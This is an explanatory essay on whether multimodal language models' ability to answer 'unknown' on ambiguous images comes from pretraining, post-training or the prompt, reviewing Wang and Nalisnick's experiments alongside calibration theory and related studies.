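# Whether zero-shot abstention in multimodal models comes from pretraining

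## What the question means

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text and answers in text. Other names for it are vision-language model, VLM, LMM and MLLM. When asked which of ten things is in a badly corrupted photograph, many models will pick one of the ten. But Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, found that adding an instruction to return "unknown" for ambiguous images often stopped the guessing.

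Abstention means withholding an answer because the evidence or the model's own knowledge is insufficient. Some authors also use the word for declining a harmful request, which is a different matter. Abstention is zero-shot when the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, and the experimenters have not trained the model for the task.

The ability to abstain zero-shot could come from pretraining, from the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or from the instruction itself. The question has no one-word answer, mostly because "ability" and "untrained" each cover several things, and because even "pretraining" is ambiguous for a multimodal model.

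### How developers build a multimodal model

Developers usually start with text alone. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. The model at this point is called a base model. It continues documents, so it may answer a question if an answer is the likely continuation, but developers have not yet trained it to behave like an assistant.

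An image encoder, a separate network usually trained on its own with pictures and captions, turns an image into a set of vectors. In the common design, a small connecting module converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the model receives them as extra tokens. Joining two separately pretrained networks is called late fusion, and most vision-language models still rely on it, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026).

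The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of training for one family of models, and all four count as pretraining. The team first trained only the connecting module, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text transcribed from images. It then trained all the parts together on about 1 trillion tokens, on about 1 trillion more with inputs four times as long, and on a final 100 billion with inputs of up to 262,144 tokens.

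Post-training is the training after pretraining that shapes how the model responds. For Qwen3-VL, it began with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on requests paired with good responses, using about 1.2 million pairs. A distillation stage followed, in which the model learned from a stronger one using only text. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Some developers also use preference training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected pairs of responses with one marked as better, and trained the model towards the better one.

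Other developers skip the joining step and train on images and text together from the first step, which *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) calls early fusion. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift toward this approach, with Llama 4 and Gemini among its examples. In the version that *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes, the training loss counts only text tokens, so the model never has to predict the image. Such a model learns about blur or darkness only if doing so helps it predict nearby words.

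The label "native" does not reliably indicate how a model was pretrained. *InternVL3* (2025) describes its method as native multimodal pretraining, but the model started from Qwen2.5, a base model that had already finished its text pretraining.

The order of the training stages also varies, which matters a good deal to the question of where abstention comes from. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built LLaVA, an influential early model, on the language model Vicuna, which they chose because it followed instructions well. They describe Vicuna as trained on machine-generated examples of instruction following, so LLaVA's language half was instruction-tuned before it was trained on any images. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers trained the image components with the pretrained language model, then swapped in the weights of the instruction-tuned one and continued training.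 For models like these, the question of whether abstention appeared "before or after instruction tuning" has no clear answer.

### Where a model could learn to abstain

A model could learn to abstain during text pretraining. People often write "I don't know", and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper mostly about text, includes such statements among the valid examples that a model may learn from. This doesn't show how much a model learns from them. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in text models, found no existing research on abstention at the pretraining stage.

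Image-text pretraining can teach abstention more directly, because it often includes questions and answers. The Qwen team included visual question answering in the first trillion-token stage. Meta's researchers added question-answer pairs late in their image pretraining, partly because they had more than they could use in fine-tuning. If the right answer to even a small share of such questions was "the picture doesn't show that", the model had some training in abstention before post-training began.

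There is some reason to think the share is small. While preparing science and mathematics exercises for pretraining, the Qwen team discarded items with corrupted images and filtered out reasoning samples with ambiguous answers. Liu and colleagues kept only questions with definite answers when they generated LLaVA's conversation data. This filtering is sensible, but it also removes the cases in which "unknown" would be correct.

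Pretraining data may come from models that have already been through post-training, which further complicates the question. The Qwen team used a fine-tuned version of its previous model to rewrite image captions. If the older model had learned to hedge about unclear images, or to describe them with false confidence, the new model could pick up the same habit during pretraining.

Post-training is the most obvious possible source of abstention, because developers can use it to teach abstention deliberately. Meta included generated refusals in Llama 3's text post-training so the model would decline questions when it was uncertain. Wen and colleagues list many text-only studies in which fine-tuning on abstention data increased abstention, sometimes so much that models refused questions they should have answered. Reinforcement learning can increase or decrease abstention, depending on whether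 "I don't know" earns a higher reward than a wrong answer.

### What "ability" covers

A model that replies "unknown" at the right moments needs three things:

- an uncertainty signal, meaning information inside the model, or in its output probabilities, that tracks whether its answer is likely to be right or the question answerable;
- an abstention policy, the rule that turns this signal into answering or abstaining;
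- an expression, the words that convey the abstention.

*UNK-VQA* (2023), a dataset paper about unanswerable questions on images, formally separates the signal for abstaining from its expression. An ordinary classifier maps each input to an answer, while a selective classifier can also return a special symbol, ⊥, to abstain. The classifier's confidence in the input is the signal, a threshold θ sets how readily it abstains, and ⊥ is the expression.

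These components can have different origins. Pretraining might supply the signal, the instruction in the prompt might set the threshold, and instruction tuning might teach the model to reply with the requested word. Someone who credits pretraining and someone who credits the prompt could then both be right about different components.

They can also differ in practice. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that three multimodal models almost never abstained on unanswerable questions under a standard prompt, but did far better on them when the prompt included a strongly worded abstention clause. The paper infers that the signal was there all along and that the models' default behaviour suppressed it. That may well be right, but the improvement alone doesn't establish it. A model with no signal would also abstain more often on unanswerable questions if the prompt pushed it hard enough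 towards "unknown". It would abstain more often on answerable questions too, so results on both kinds matter.

Models can also abstain without being uncertain. In text-only models, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) finds that adding an extra option to a question can trigger abstention on problems the models can solve, while their middle layers still hold the correct answer. According to the paper, this happens because instruction tuning teaches models the surface pattern of abstaining. A reply of "unknown" is therefore weak evidence of an uncertainty signal, at least until someone has checked that such replies vary with difficulty or image quality.

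### What "untrained" covers

On the weakest reading, "untrained" means that the experimenter did no training. Wang and Nalisnick's method fits this reading because they took released models and changed the prompt. They describe the ability as "derived from their instruction-following behavior", which instruction tuning is designed to improve, and they don't claim that the ability owes nothing to post-training.

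A stronger reading is that nobody, including the developer, ever trained the model to abstain. Llama 3 doesn't meet this condition, since its text post-training included training to abstain. Outsiders can't check most commercial models, because the developers don't publish their post-training data. Even if a model meets the condition, its abstention could still come from post-training. Practice at obeying "reply in one word" may carry over to obeying "reply 'unknown' if the image is unclear", even if no training example involved an unclear image.

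Read strictly, the question is about models with no post-training of any kind. Only base models qualify, because only in them could pretraining be the sole source of what the model learned. LLaVA does not qualify because its language model had already been instruction-tuned. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a better candidate, LoopVL-Base, which its developers produced by pretraining their own language model and adding images, before any supervised fine-tuning. If such a model abstained successfully, its success would be attributable to pretraining as developers now practise it. That pretraining includes question-answer pairs and machine-written captions, so the result would not show that raw web text is enough.

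### Measuring it

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician Philip Dawid's comparison with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

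ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 80% of them right, then gives 50 more at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

A low ECE is not enough for good abstention, because the confidence scores must also separate likely successes from likely failures. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every question and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, but its scores give no basis for choosing which questions to skip.

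Two further measures describe the behaviour itself. Coverage is the share of all questions the model answers. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. If a model is given 100 questions about images, 20 of them unanswerable, and abstains on 16 of those 20 and on 10 of the other 80, its coverage is 74% and its abstention recall is 80%. Neither number means much alone, since a model that always replied "unknown" would have perfect recall and zero coverage.

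Wen and colleagues define recall more broadly, also counting answerable questions that the model got wrong as cases where it should have abstained. If the model above gave 14 wrong answers to answerable questions, its recall under their formula would be 16 out of 34, or 47%. Because the same behaviour can produce different recall figures, comparing figures across papers requires some care.

It also matters why the model is uncertain. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, as when a photograph is so noisy that nobody could say what it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when the photograph is sharp but the model never learned to recognise that species of beetle. Much of the text-only evidence concerns missing knowledge, such as the birthdays of obscure people, while unclear images mainly involve aleatoric uncertainty. A model might handle one type well and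 the other badly.

### When abstaining pays

Suppose a model's confidence p is the true probability that its answer is right. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × c = p(1 + c) − c

This is greater than zero, and so better than abstaining, only when p exceeds c/(1 + c). Suppose the model's confidence on three questions is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and only the penalty for a mistake changes.

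| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score at p = 0.9 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.4 | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | none |
| c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.2 | one |
| c = 3 | 0.75 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 | two |

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule but start from the confidence threshold. They would tell the model to answer only above a confidence t, and set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t). (They list a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but this looks like a slip, as their formula gives 3.) The top row of the table shows what they criticize in ordinary benchmarks. When a wrong answer scores no worse than "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

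The three confidences are the same in every row, so the replies differ only because the policy changed. Someone who saw only the replies would see the model go from never abstaining to abstaining twice, and might conclude that it had gained a new ability.

An instruction not to guess may affect a real model as if it had raised c. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of abstention in multimodal models, found that such a prompt increased refusals on both unanswerable and answerable questions. The average score rose on one of the benchmarks, but the paper attributed the gain to a broad shift towards caution, with little sign that the model had become better at choosing when to abstain.

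## The 2025 experiment that raised the question

Wang and Nalisnick first presented their finding in *Vision language models can implicitly quantify aleatoric uncertainty*, a short paper at a workshop of ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. "Implicitly" means that the model never gives a score for its uncertainty, so the experimenter can judge it only by whether the model classifies an image or rejects it. Wang and Nalisnick reported in the abstract that adding one instruction, to output "Unknown" when uncertain, got the models to reject unclear images while staying accurate on the ones they classified. They wrote that this ability "emerges without additional training or in-context learning".

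Wang and Nalisnick are less optimistic in the longer paper of May 2025. They report that the models tend to follow instructions too strictly, so a model told to pick a label picks one even when the image can't be classified. They also describe a set of galaxy photographs, absent from the workshop abstract, on which the "unknown" option barely helped.

A journal version followed in 2026 under a new title, *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* Its abstract makes the same claims about the results as the May one and differs mainly in tone. It describes the tests as a "sanity check" on "classic" challenges, and it calls a measure of uncertainty "simple" where the May abstract called it "novel". Neither of these later abstracts repeats the workshop version's line about what the ability emerges without.

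### Neither description names pretraining as the source

In the workshop sentence, "untrained" means only that the experimenters did no training of their own and put no worked examples in the prompt. The sentence is not a claim about pretraining, though it is easy to misread as one. Wang and Nalisnick describe the models as pretrained and then instruction-tuned, so the abstention could come from anything the developers did in either stage.

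The longer paper's phrase "instruction-following behavior" seems to point to post-training instead, but it explains only why a model follows the request to return "unknown". It doesn't explain where the model got the uncertainty signal that distinguishes the ambiguous images. Even the instruction-following may come partly from the question-answer pairs in pretraining.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and Nalisnick go further, writing that the models are "internally aware of the uncertainty in the input" and that prompting has to "activate" this awareness. This claim implies that the finished model contains an uncertainty signal, but not which stage of training put it there.

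### Six models and one extra line

The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B, and four Alibaba models: Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 72B. (The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.) All six were released between July 2024 and February 2025, so they are well behind the models of late 2026. Wang and Nalisnick treated them as black boxes, using only the text of each reply and not the probabilities behind it.

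Their prompt for damaged photographs listed ten classes, stated that the image belonged to one of them, and asked for step-by-step reasoning followed by a label. The model had permission to abstain only if the prompt included an extra line with the instruction to return "unknown" "if you find an image very ambiguous and cannot confidently classify it".

The experiment included two kinds of test. In anomaly detection, some images belong to none of the available classes, and the correct answer is "unknown". In classification with rejection, every image has a correct class, but some are so damaged or ambiguous that a model should decline to classify them.

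### Images that fit no class

The first anomaly test used the ten classes of CIFAR-10, an old standard set of small pictures. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The test pictures came from ImageNet, a much larger collection sorted into a thousand classes. Wang and Nalisnick took 1,800 ImageNet pictures that fitted the CIFAR-10 classes and 1,200 that didn't, and told the models to label the second group "unknown". ImageNet had no good match for deer or horse, so those two classes stayed on the list without any pictures. This test is hard for older methods because the pictures that don't fit come from the same collection as the rest and look much like them.

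Recall is the share of misfits to which a model replied "unknown", and precision is the share of its "unknown" replies that were correct. A model replying at random would get a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.4. Recall ranged from 0.718 for Llama 3.2 11B to 0.986 for Qwen2.5 72B, and precision was above 0.96 for every model. Qwen2.5 72B replied "unknown" to about 1,183 of the 1,200 misfits and about 29 of the 1,800 legitimate pictures. Llama replied "unknown" to about 862 misfits and assigned the other 338 or so to one of the ten classes.

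These are good numbers, but it's not clear that they measure uncertainty. A sharp photograph of a piano is unambiguous. The right reply is "unknown" only because "piano" is missing from the list, and a model can give that reply by recognising the piano with full confidence and checking the list. "Unknown" is in effect an eleventh class, which is different from the aleatoric uncertainty in the workshop paper's title.

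Some of the misses may also be due to the labels. Kisel (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found that scores on this sort of task depend heavily on label quality and the details of the protocol, and reannotated 625 ImageNet classes to allow several labels per picture. If a photograph labelled "piano" has a cat sitting on the lid, a model that answers "cat" is marked wrong even though the answer is reasonable.

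The second anomaly test used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are traces of the heart's electrical activity. The models had to sort them into normal and abnormal and reject anything that wasn't an ECG. The test used 500 normal traces, 500 abnormal ones and 500 fakes. Each fake was a scribble that a program made by joining 128 randomly placed points with a thin black line. Qwen2.5 3B classified one such scribble when the prompt didn't permit rejection, but answered "Unknown" when a line permitting it was added.

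Across all 1,500 images, the results varied widely. The last column is calculated from the precision and recall figures that Wang and Nalisnick report.

| Model | Recall (fakes rejected) | Precision | Real ECGs rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.308 | 0.698 | about 67 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.994 | 0.998 | about 1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.000 | 0.598 | about 336 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.972 | 0.907 | about 50 |
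| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.000 | 0.398 | about 756 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 0.360 | about 889 |

GPT-4o-mini rejected every fake, but it also rejected almost nine in ten of the real traces. Its precision of 0.36 is barely better than the 0.333 a program would get by answering "unknown" to everything, and that program would have the same recall. Wang and Nalisnick praise the Qwen models' precision and recall on this test. Their praise is fair for the two 7B models but much too generous for Qwen2.5 72B.

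They describe GPT-4o-mini's behaviour as over-rejection, but the model may have been following the prompt, which asked for "unknown" both when the signal didn't look like an ECG and when the model couldn't classify it as normal or abnormal. A model that can't read ECGs should reject nearly all of them under that instruction, and the scoring would count all of those rejections as mistakes. Precision and recall can't show which reading is right. It would help to know how well each model told normal traces from abnormal ones when it did answer.

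### Damaged photographs

The test on corrupted ImageNet images is the most relevant to the question. Wang and Nalisnick took 1,000 ImageNet pictures that fit the CIFAR-10 classes and damaged them at increasing strength in four ways: random noise, blur, coarse pixels, and PixMix, which blends other patterns into the picture. Every image has a right answer, and abstention makes sense only because the damage hides it.

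When told only to classify the pictures, the models became less accurate as the noise increased. Some of them rejected the noisiest pictures even though the prompt didn't include that option, so the extra line can't be the whole explanation for those models. With the line added, accuracy on the pictures the models still classified was much higher, and close to perfect in several settings. The other three kinds of damage gave similar results.

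A rise in accuracy on the answered pictures is better evidence than a rise in abstention. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 noisy pictures right. If it abstains on 40 of them at random, it will still be right on about 60% of the rest. If its accuracy on the rest goes up to 95%, it must have dropped mostly pictures it would have got wrong. The cautious prompt in *Dr. No* improved this accuracy only a little, while the extra line in Wang and Nalisnick's prompt improved it a lot. However, a model can be highly accurate on the pictures it answers while answering few of them.

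Offering "unknown" does not always get models to abstain on degraded images, though. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) asked yes/no questions about whether an object was present in a degraded picture and included an explicit "unknown" option. Most models still rarely chose it, even when the visual evidence was extremely weak or absent. The two experiments differ in task and wording, so it's hard to say why their results differ. One plausible factor is that "no" is a natural answer when a model can't see the object, while "frog" is not a natural answer to an image of static.

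### The caption-diversity score

An accept-or-reject reply gives one bit of information per image. Wang and Nalisnick wanted a graded score, one that would be higher for the images a model was more likely to reject. Their idea was to ask for captions. If a picture is clear, a model should describe it in much the same way each time, and if it could be several different things, the descriptions should wander. They computed the score in four steps:

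1. Ask the model for a short description of the image, 20 times over, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the captions can differ.
2. Turn each caption into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, a separate network that places sentences of similar meaning close together.
3. Take the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. Twenty captions make 190 pairs.
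4. Average these similarities and subtract the result from 1.

With K captions and vectors e₁ to e_K, the score is

D = 1 − [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ_{i<j} cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

With three captions instead of twenty, pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would average 0.8, so the diversity would be 0.2. If a noisier version of the picture gave similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the diversity would be 0.6.

As Wang and Nalisnick had predicted, the score rose with the level of damage to the corrupted photographs for all the models, and the images that a model rejected had more diverse captions than the ones it classified. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answers, so they suggest that practitioners could use it to predict whether a model will abstain sensibly on a new kind of image.

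The score also matters to the question of origins. The caption prompt doesn't mention uncertainty or "unknown", so if diversity still tracks the images that the model later rejects, something related to uncertainty was present before the model was told to abstain. That would count against the view that the instruction creates the whole ability. It wouldn't show whether the ability comes from pretraining or post-training, because the captions came from the same instruction-tuned models.

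Caption diversity is an imperfect measure of uncertainty. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, studied semantic entropy, a related measure that also depends on how much a model's sampled answers vary. They found that overconfident visual embeddings (the vectors that the image encoder produces) suppress this variation, so semantic entropy understates uncertainty on ambiguous images. Caption diversity could understate it for the same reason. It could also fail on a very noisy picture. If all 20 captions read "a grainy grey image", diversity would be low even though the model could not identify what the picture showed.

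### The failure on galaxies

Galaxy Zoo volunteers classify photographs of galaxies by shape, working through a decision tree of questions. The data include how much the volunteers agreed on each picture's most popular category, which measures ambiguity without depending on any model. Wang and Nalisnick drew 5,000 pictures from four categories: smooth and round, smooth and cigar-shaped, disks seen edge-on, and spirals without a central bar. They grouped the pictures by agreement, with cut-offs at 75% and 50%.

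The models' accuracy fell as the volunteers' agreement fell. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because the "right" answer is uncertain when fewer than half of the volunteers chose the most popular category. But a model that could detect the ambiguity would have abstained on the disputed pictures and kept its accuracy up on the others. The prompt contained the same sentence about ambiguous images as before, but this time the sentence helped only marginally.

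The models' captions were also about as diverse for disputed galaxies as for clear ones. Wang and Nalisnick sampled several answers per image, averaged the predictions, and took the highest probability as the model's confidence. This confidence didn't change with the level of disagreement either.

Wang and Nalisnick attribute the failure to abstain to the models knowing too little about galaxies to notice when one is ambiguous. They cite earlier work in which CLIP, a widely used general model for matching images to text, did much worse at classifying galaxies than a version fine-tuned for the job. This is good evidence that general models know little about galaxies, but not direct evidence that this is why they fail to abstain. Wang and Nalisnick present the explanation as a hypothesis in the body of the paper but as a fact in the abstract. They suggest giving the models the astronomers'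 decision tree to work through, which would be a fair test, but they did not try it.

Their explanation fits a broader pattern. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, Azad, Hossain, Shanto and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty estimates across multimodal models, found that larger models consistently did better in their benchmark, and concluded that "models that know more also know better what they don't know". This advantage doesn't necessarily carry over to abstention. In the ECG results, the largest Qwen model rejected three-quarters of the real traces, while a much smaller one rejected almost none.

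Two other features of the galaxy test could have contributed. The prompts for both classifying and captioning galaxies began by telling the model it was an expert astronomer, while the ImageNet prompts had nothing similar. A model playing an expert may well sound surer of itself and repeat the same technical vocabulary. The ambiguity also differs from the kind caused by noise, which hides what a picture shows. A galaxy halfway between round and cigar-shaped can be perfectly sharp, and a model could describe it as "slightly elongated" 20 times in a row without being sure which category it belongs to. However, the confidence taken from sampled answers was flat too, which weakens this second explanation.

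If missing knowledge is the cause, the galaxy results count against the view that the instruction alone produces abstention. The same instruction worked on photographs of everyday things and failed on galaxies, so the models must have learned something about everyday things that they hadn't learned about galaxies. Pretraining is the natural candidate for the source, since models acquire most of their general knowledge there. But instruction-tuning data presumably also contains far more dogs and trucks than galaxies, and a model could have learned from it how to handle unclear pictures of dogs and trucks.

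### Label only, or caption first

Wang and Nalisnick normally prompted the model to reason step by step before answering. In an appendix, they compared this standard prompt with one that allowed only a label as output and one that required the model to caption the image first, then answer from both the caption and the image. Recall on the CIFAR-10 test was as follows.

| Model | Label only | Reasoning, then label | Caption, then label |
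|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.492 | 0.718 | 0.897 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.215 | 0.757 | 0.917 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.549 | 0.782 | 0.725 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.837 | 0.967 | 0.972 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.987 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.974 |

Qwen2 7B caught about one in five misfits when it could output only a label, and more than nine in ten when it had to write a caption first. Precision was at least 0.96 with every prompt, so the extra recall did not come from rejecting inputs indiscriminately. The newer models varied much less across prompts, except for Qwen2.5 3B, which suggests that model size matters as well as age.

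The results were similar for the corrupted photographs. When Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 could output only a label, they seldom rejected anything, and allowing them to say "unknown" barely improved their accuracy. They began to reject ambiguous images once they had to write a caption. Wang and Nalisnick conclude that these two models can't reason "silently" about uncertainty and have to put the image into words first. They add that the other models might be doing something verbal internally without writing it down.

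With the same weights, Qwen2 7B looks either nearly incapable of this task or quite good at it, depending on what the prompt lets it write before it answers. A low score under a single prompt is therefore poor evidence that training failed to supply the ability. This is especially true for base models, which have not been post-trained to write out a caption or a chain of reasoning on request. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction to abstain. That would require varying only the instruction while keeping the reply format fixed.

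### What the design can show

All six models that Wang and Nalisnick tested had already been through post-training. They included no base models, so their experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. They set out to learn whether released models are robust, and they answered that question fairly well. Researchers have measured the calibration of base models directly, but in different experiments on text-only models.

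The paper's comparisons don't show whether abstention comes from pretraining or post-training. Qwen2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B are about the same size, but label-only recall rose from 0.215 in the older model to 0.837 in the newer, so something in the training improved abstention a great deal. A new version of a model usually comes with both new pretraining and new post-training, however, and the recall figures don't separate their effects. Recall under the standard prompt also rose with size across the three Qwen2.5 models, from 0.782 to 0.967 to 0.986, but a larger model can learn more from both stages.

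The models had probably also seen many of the test images before. ImageNet has been public for well over a decade, and its pictures and labels are widely available online. Older studies of image classifiers tested uncertainty with inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Wang and Nalisnick accept that this idea doesn't carry over to models trained on so much data. The models may also have seen similar image damage in training. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) observes that multimodal models cope fairly well with the usual kinds of damage, and presumes this is because such damage appears so often in the training data.

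Such familiarity might help a model recognise a truck through the noise, or notice when the noise has made it unrecognisable. The model could have acquired it at any stage that involved images, from captioned photographs in pretraining to question-answer pairs in instruction tuning. Using photographs taken after the developers had finished collecting their data would rule out familiarity with the pictures themselves, but not with blur and grain, which appear in any large collection of photographs.

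## The view that pretraining supplies the ability

The argument for pretraining is strongest for the uncertainty signal. A model that predicts text well must have learned how often its predictions are correct, so its probabilities after pretraining should reflect its accuracy. On this view, post-training mostly changes how the model replies and may even make the probabilities less reliable, while an instruction to return "unknown" uses a signal the model already had. The supporting experiments all used text without images.

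### Why next-token prediction rewards calibration

At each step of pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The loss is 0.69 if that token had a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 if it had a probability of 0.01.

Suppose there are many places in the text where a model gives its favourite continuation a probability of 70%, but that continuation is right only 60% of the time. If we treat all the other continuations as one, the average loss at confidence q is

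L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.696 at q = 0.7 and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at q = 0.6. The model could therefore lower its loss by being slightly less confident in all these places, without learning any new facts. Accuracy gives no such incentive, because the most likely continuation is the same at 60% as at 70%.

Kalai and colleagues give a general version of the argument. They consider all the strings to which a base model assigns more than some threshold probability. P̂ is the share of the model's output that falls in this set, and P is the share of the training text that does. They then multiply the model's probability for each of these strings by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the loss changes with s at a rate of P̂ − P. If the two shares differ, a small change in s in one direction lowers the loss, so the shares must be equal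 in a model that has reached a minimum. This holds for any class of models flexible enough to make the adjustment.

Kalai and colleagues point out that this is a weak kind of calibration. It concerns a single threshold, and even an uninformed model that spread its probability evenly over all strings would pass. But cross-entropy also rewards telling easy cases from hard ones. Suppose the 60% in the example above is an average of places where the favourite is right 90% of the time and equally many where it is right 30% of the time. A model that gives 60% everywhere has a loss of 0.673, while one that gives 90% and 30% in the right places has a loss of 0.468. This reduction is much larger than the first one, and a model can achieve it only if it has some internal way of telling the two kinds of place apart.

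### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions make this easy to check, because the whole answer can be one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied four of Anthropic's text-only models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. They labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and compared the probability a model gave each letter with how often that letter was right.

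The largest models were well calibrated on BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that are hard for language models. Calibration improved with model size and with five worked examples in the prompt. It was typically good even without examples, which matters because zero-shot abstention also uses none.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences between responses. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but adjusting a single number, the temperature T, largely corrected this. The adjustment replaces each probability p with a new one proportional to p^(1/T), so values of T above 1 pull the probabilities closer together. At T = 2.5, the value they used, a split of 95% to 5% between two options becomes roughly 76% to 24%.

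The same temperature worked on three different tests. Post-training had exaggerated the models' confidence, but they must still have held most of the information about which answers were doubtful, because a single temperature contains no information about any particular question. This supports the pretraining view, although Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no temperature can correct.

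OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains the best-known illustration of the same effect, two calibration plots for multiple-choice questions that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The model's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less well afterwards. Both plots describe the same model at different stages, so differences in pretraining can't explain the change.

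Developers seem to have stopped publishing such plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe this as an illustration, not a complete survey. Still, it means the public evidence on the largest models' pretraining is several years old.

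### Calibration during pretraining

If pretraining produces calibration, calibration should appear during training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of eight text-only models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained every size on the same data in the same order and released copies saved during training. Zhu and colleagues compared all eight sizes, then followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model from step 256 to the final step, 143,000.

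The three tasks were predicting a token in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

The expected calibration error on ordinary text was below 0.1 for every model size. It fell very early in training and stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model's probabilities can be well calibrated before it has learned much. On names, which test factual knowledge, both accuracy and calibration depended more on model size and training. Copies saved before step 1,000 were almost never right about names at any level of confidence, so any calibration the later copies had on facts must have come from pretraining.

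The MMLU result is weaker evidence of a usable signal than the results on names. Accuracy barely rose above chance, but calibration improved with size and, except at the last step, with training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. Those models' confidence did fall into a lower, narrower range, which is appropriate for a model that is mostly guessing. But a model that gave 25% to each of four options on every question would also be perfectly calibrated.

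### From tokens to meanings

All of these results concern the probability of a single token. An answer in the model's own words is harder to assess. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and the probability of any one of these strings doesn't tell us how sure the model is about the city. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence over meanings, in three steps:

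1. Sample 50 answers to the same question, using the model's probabilities as they stand (a temperature of 1).
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. For trivia questions, they used another language model to judge which answers matched.
3. Take the largest group's share of the answers as the model's semantic confidence, and check whether that group's answer is right.

If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest group of answers is correct about 70% of the time across all the questions where its semantic confidence is 70%.

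It isn't obvious that a base model should have this property, since pretraining never groups answers by meaning. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer extends the cross-entropy argument. Suppose again that a model is 70% confident on some set of questions and right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every string in the largest group by 9/14 and rescaling, which takes the group from 70% to 60%. In general, the adjusted probability of a string z is

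p′(z) ∝ p(z) × exp(τ(c)) if z is in the largest group, and p′(z) ∝ p(z) otherwise

Here c is the semantic confidence, and τ is any function that maps each confidence level to a number between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this form would lower its loss.

They then assume that pretraining finds any improvement the model can easily learn. This is plausible, and earlier theory gives it some support, but nobody has proved it for real language models.

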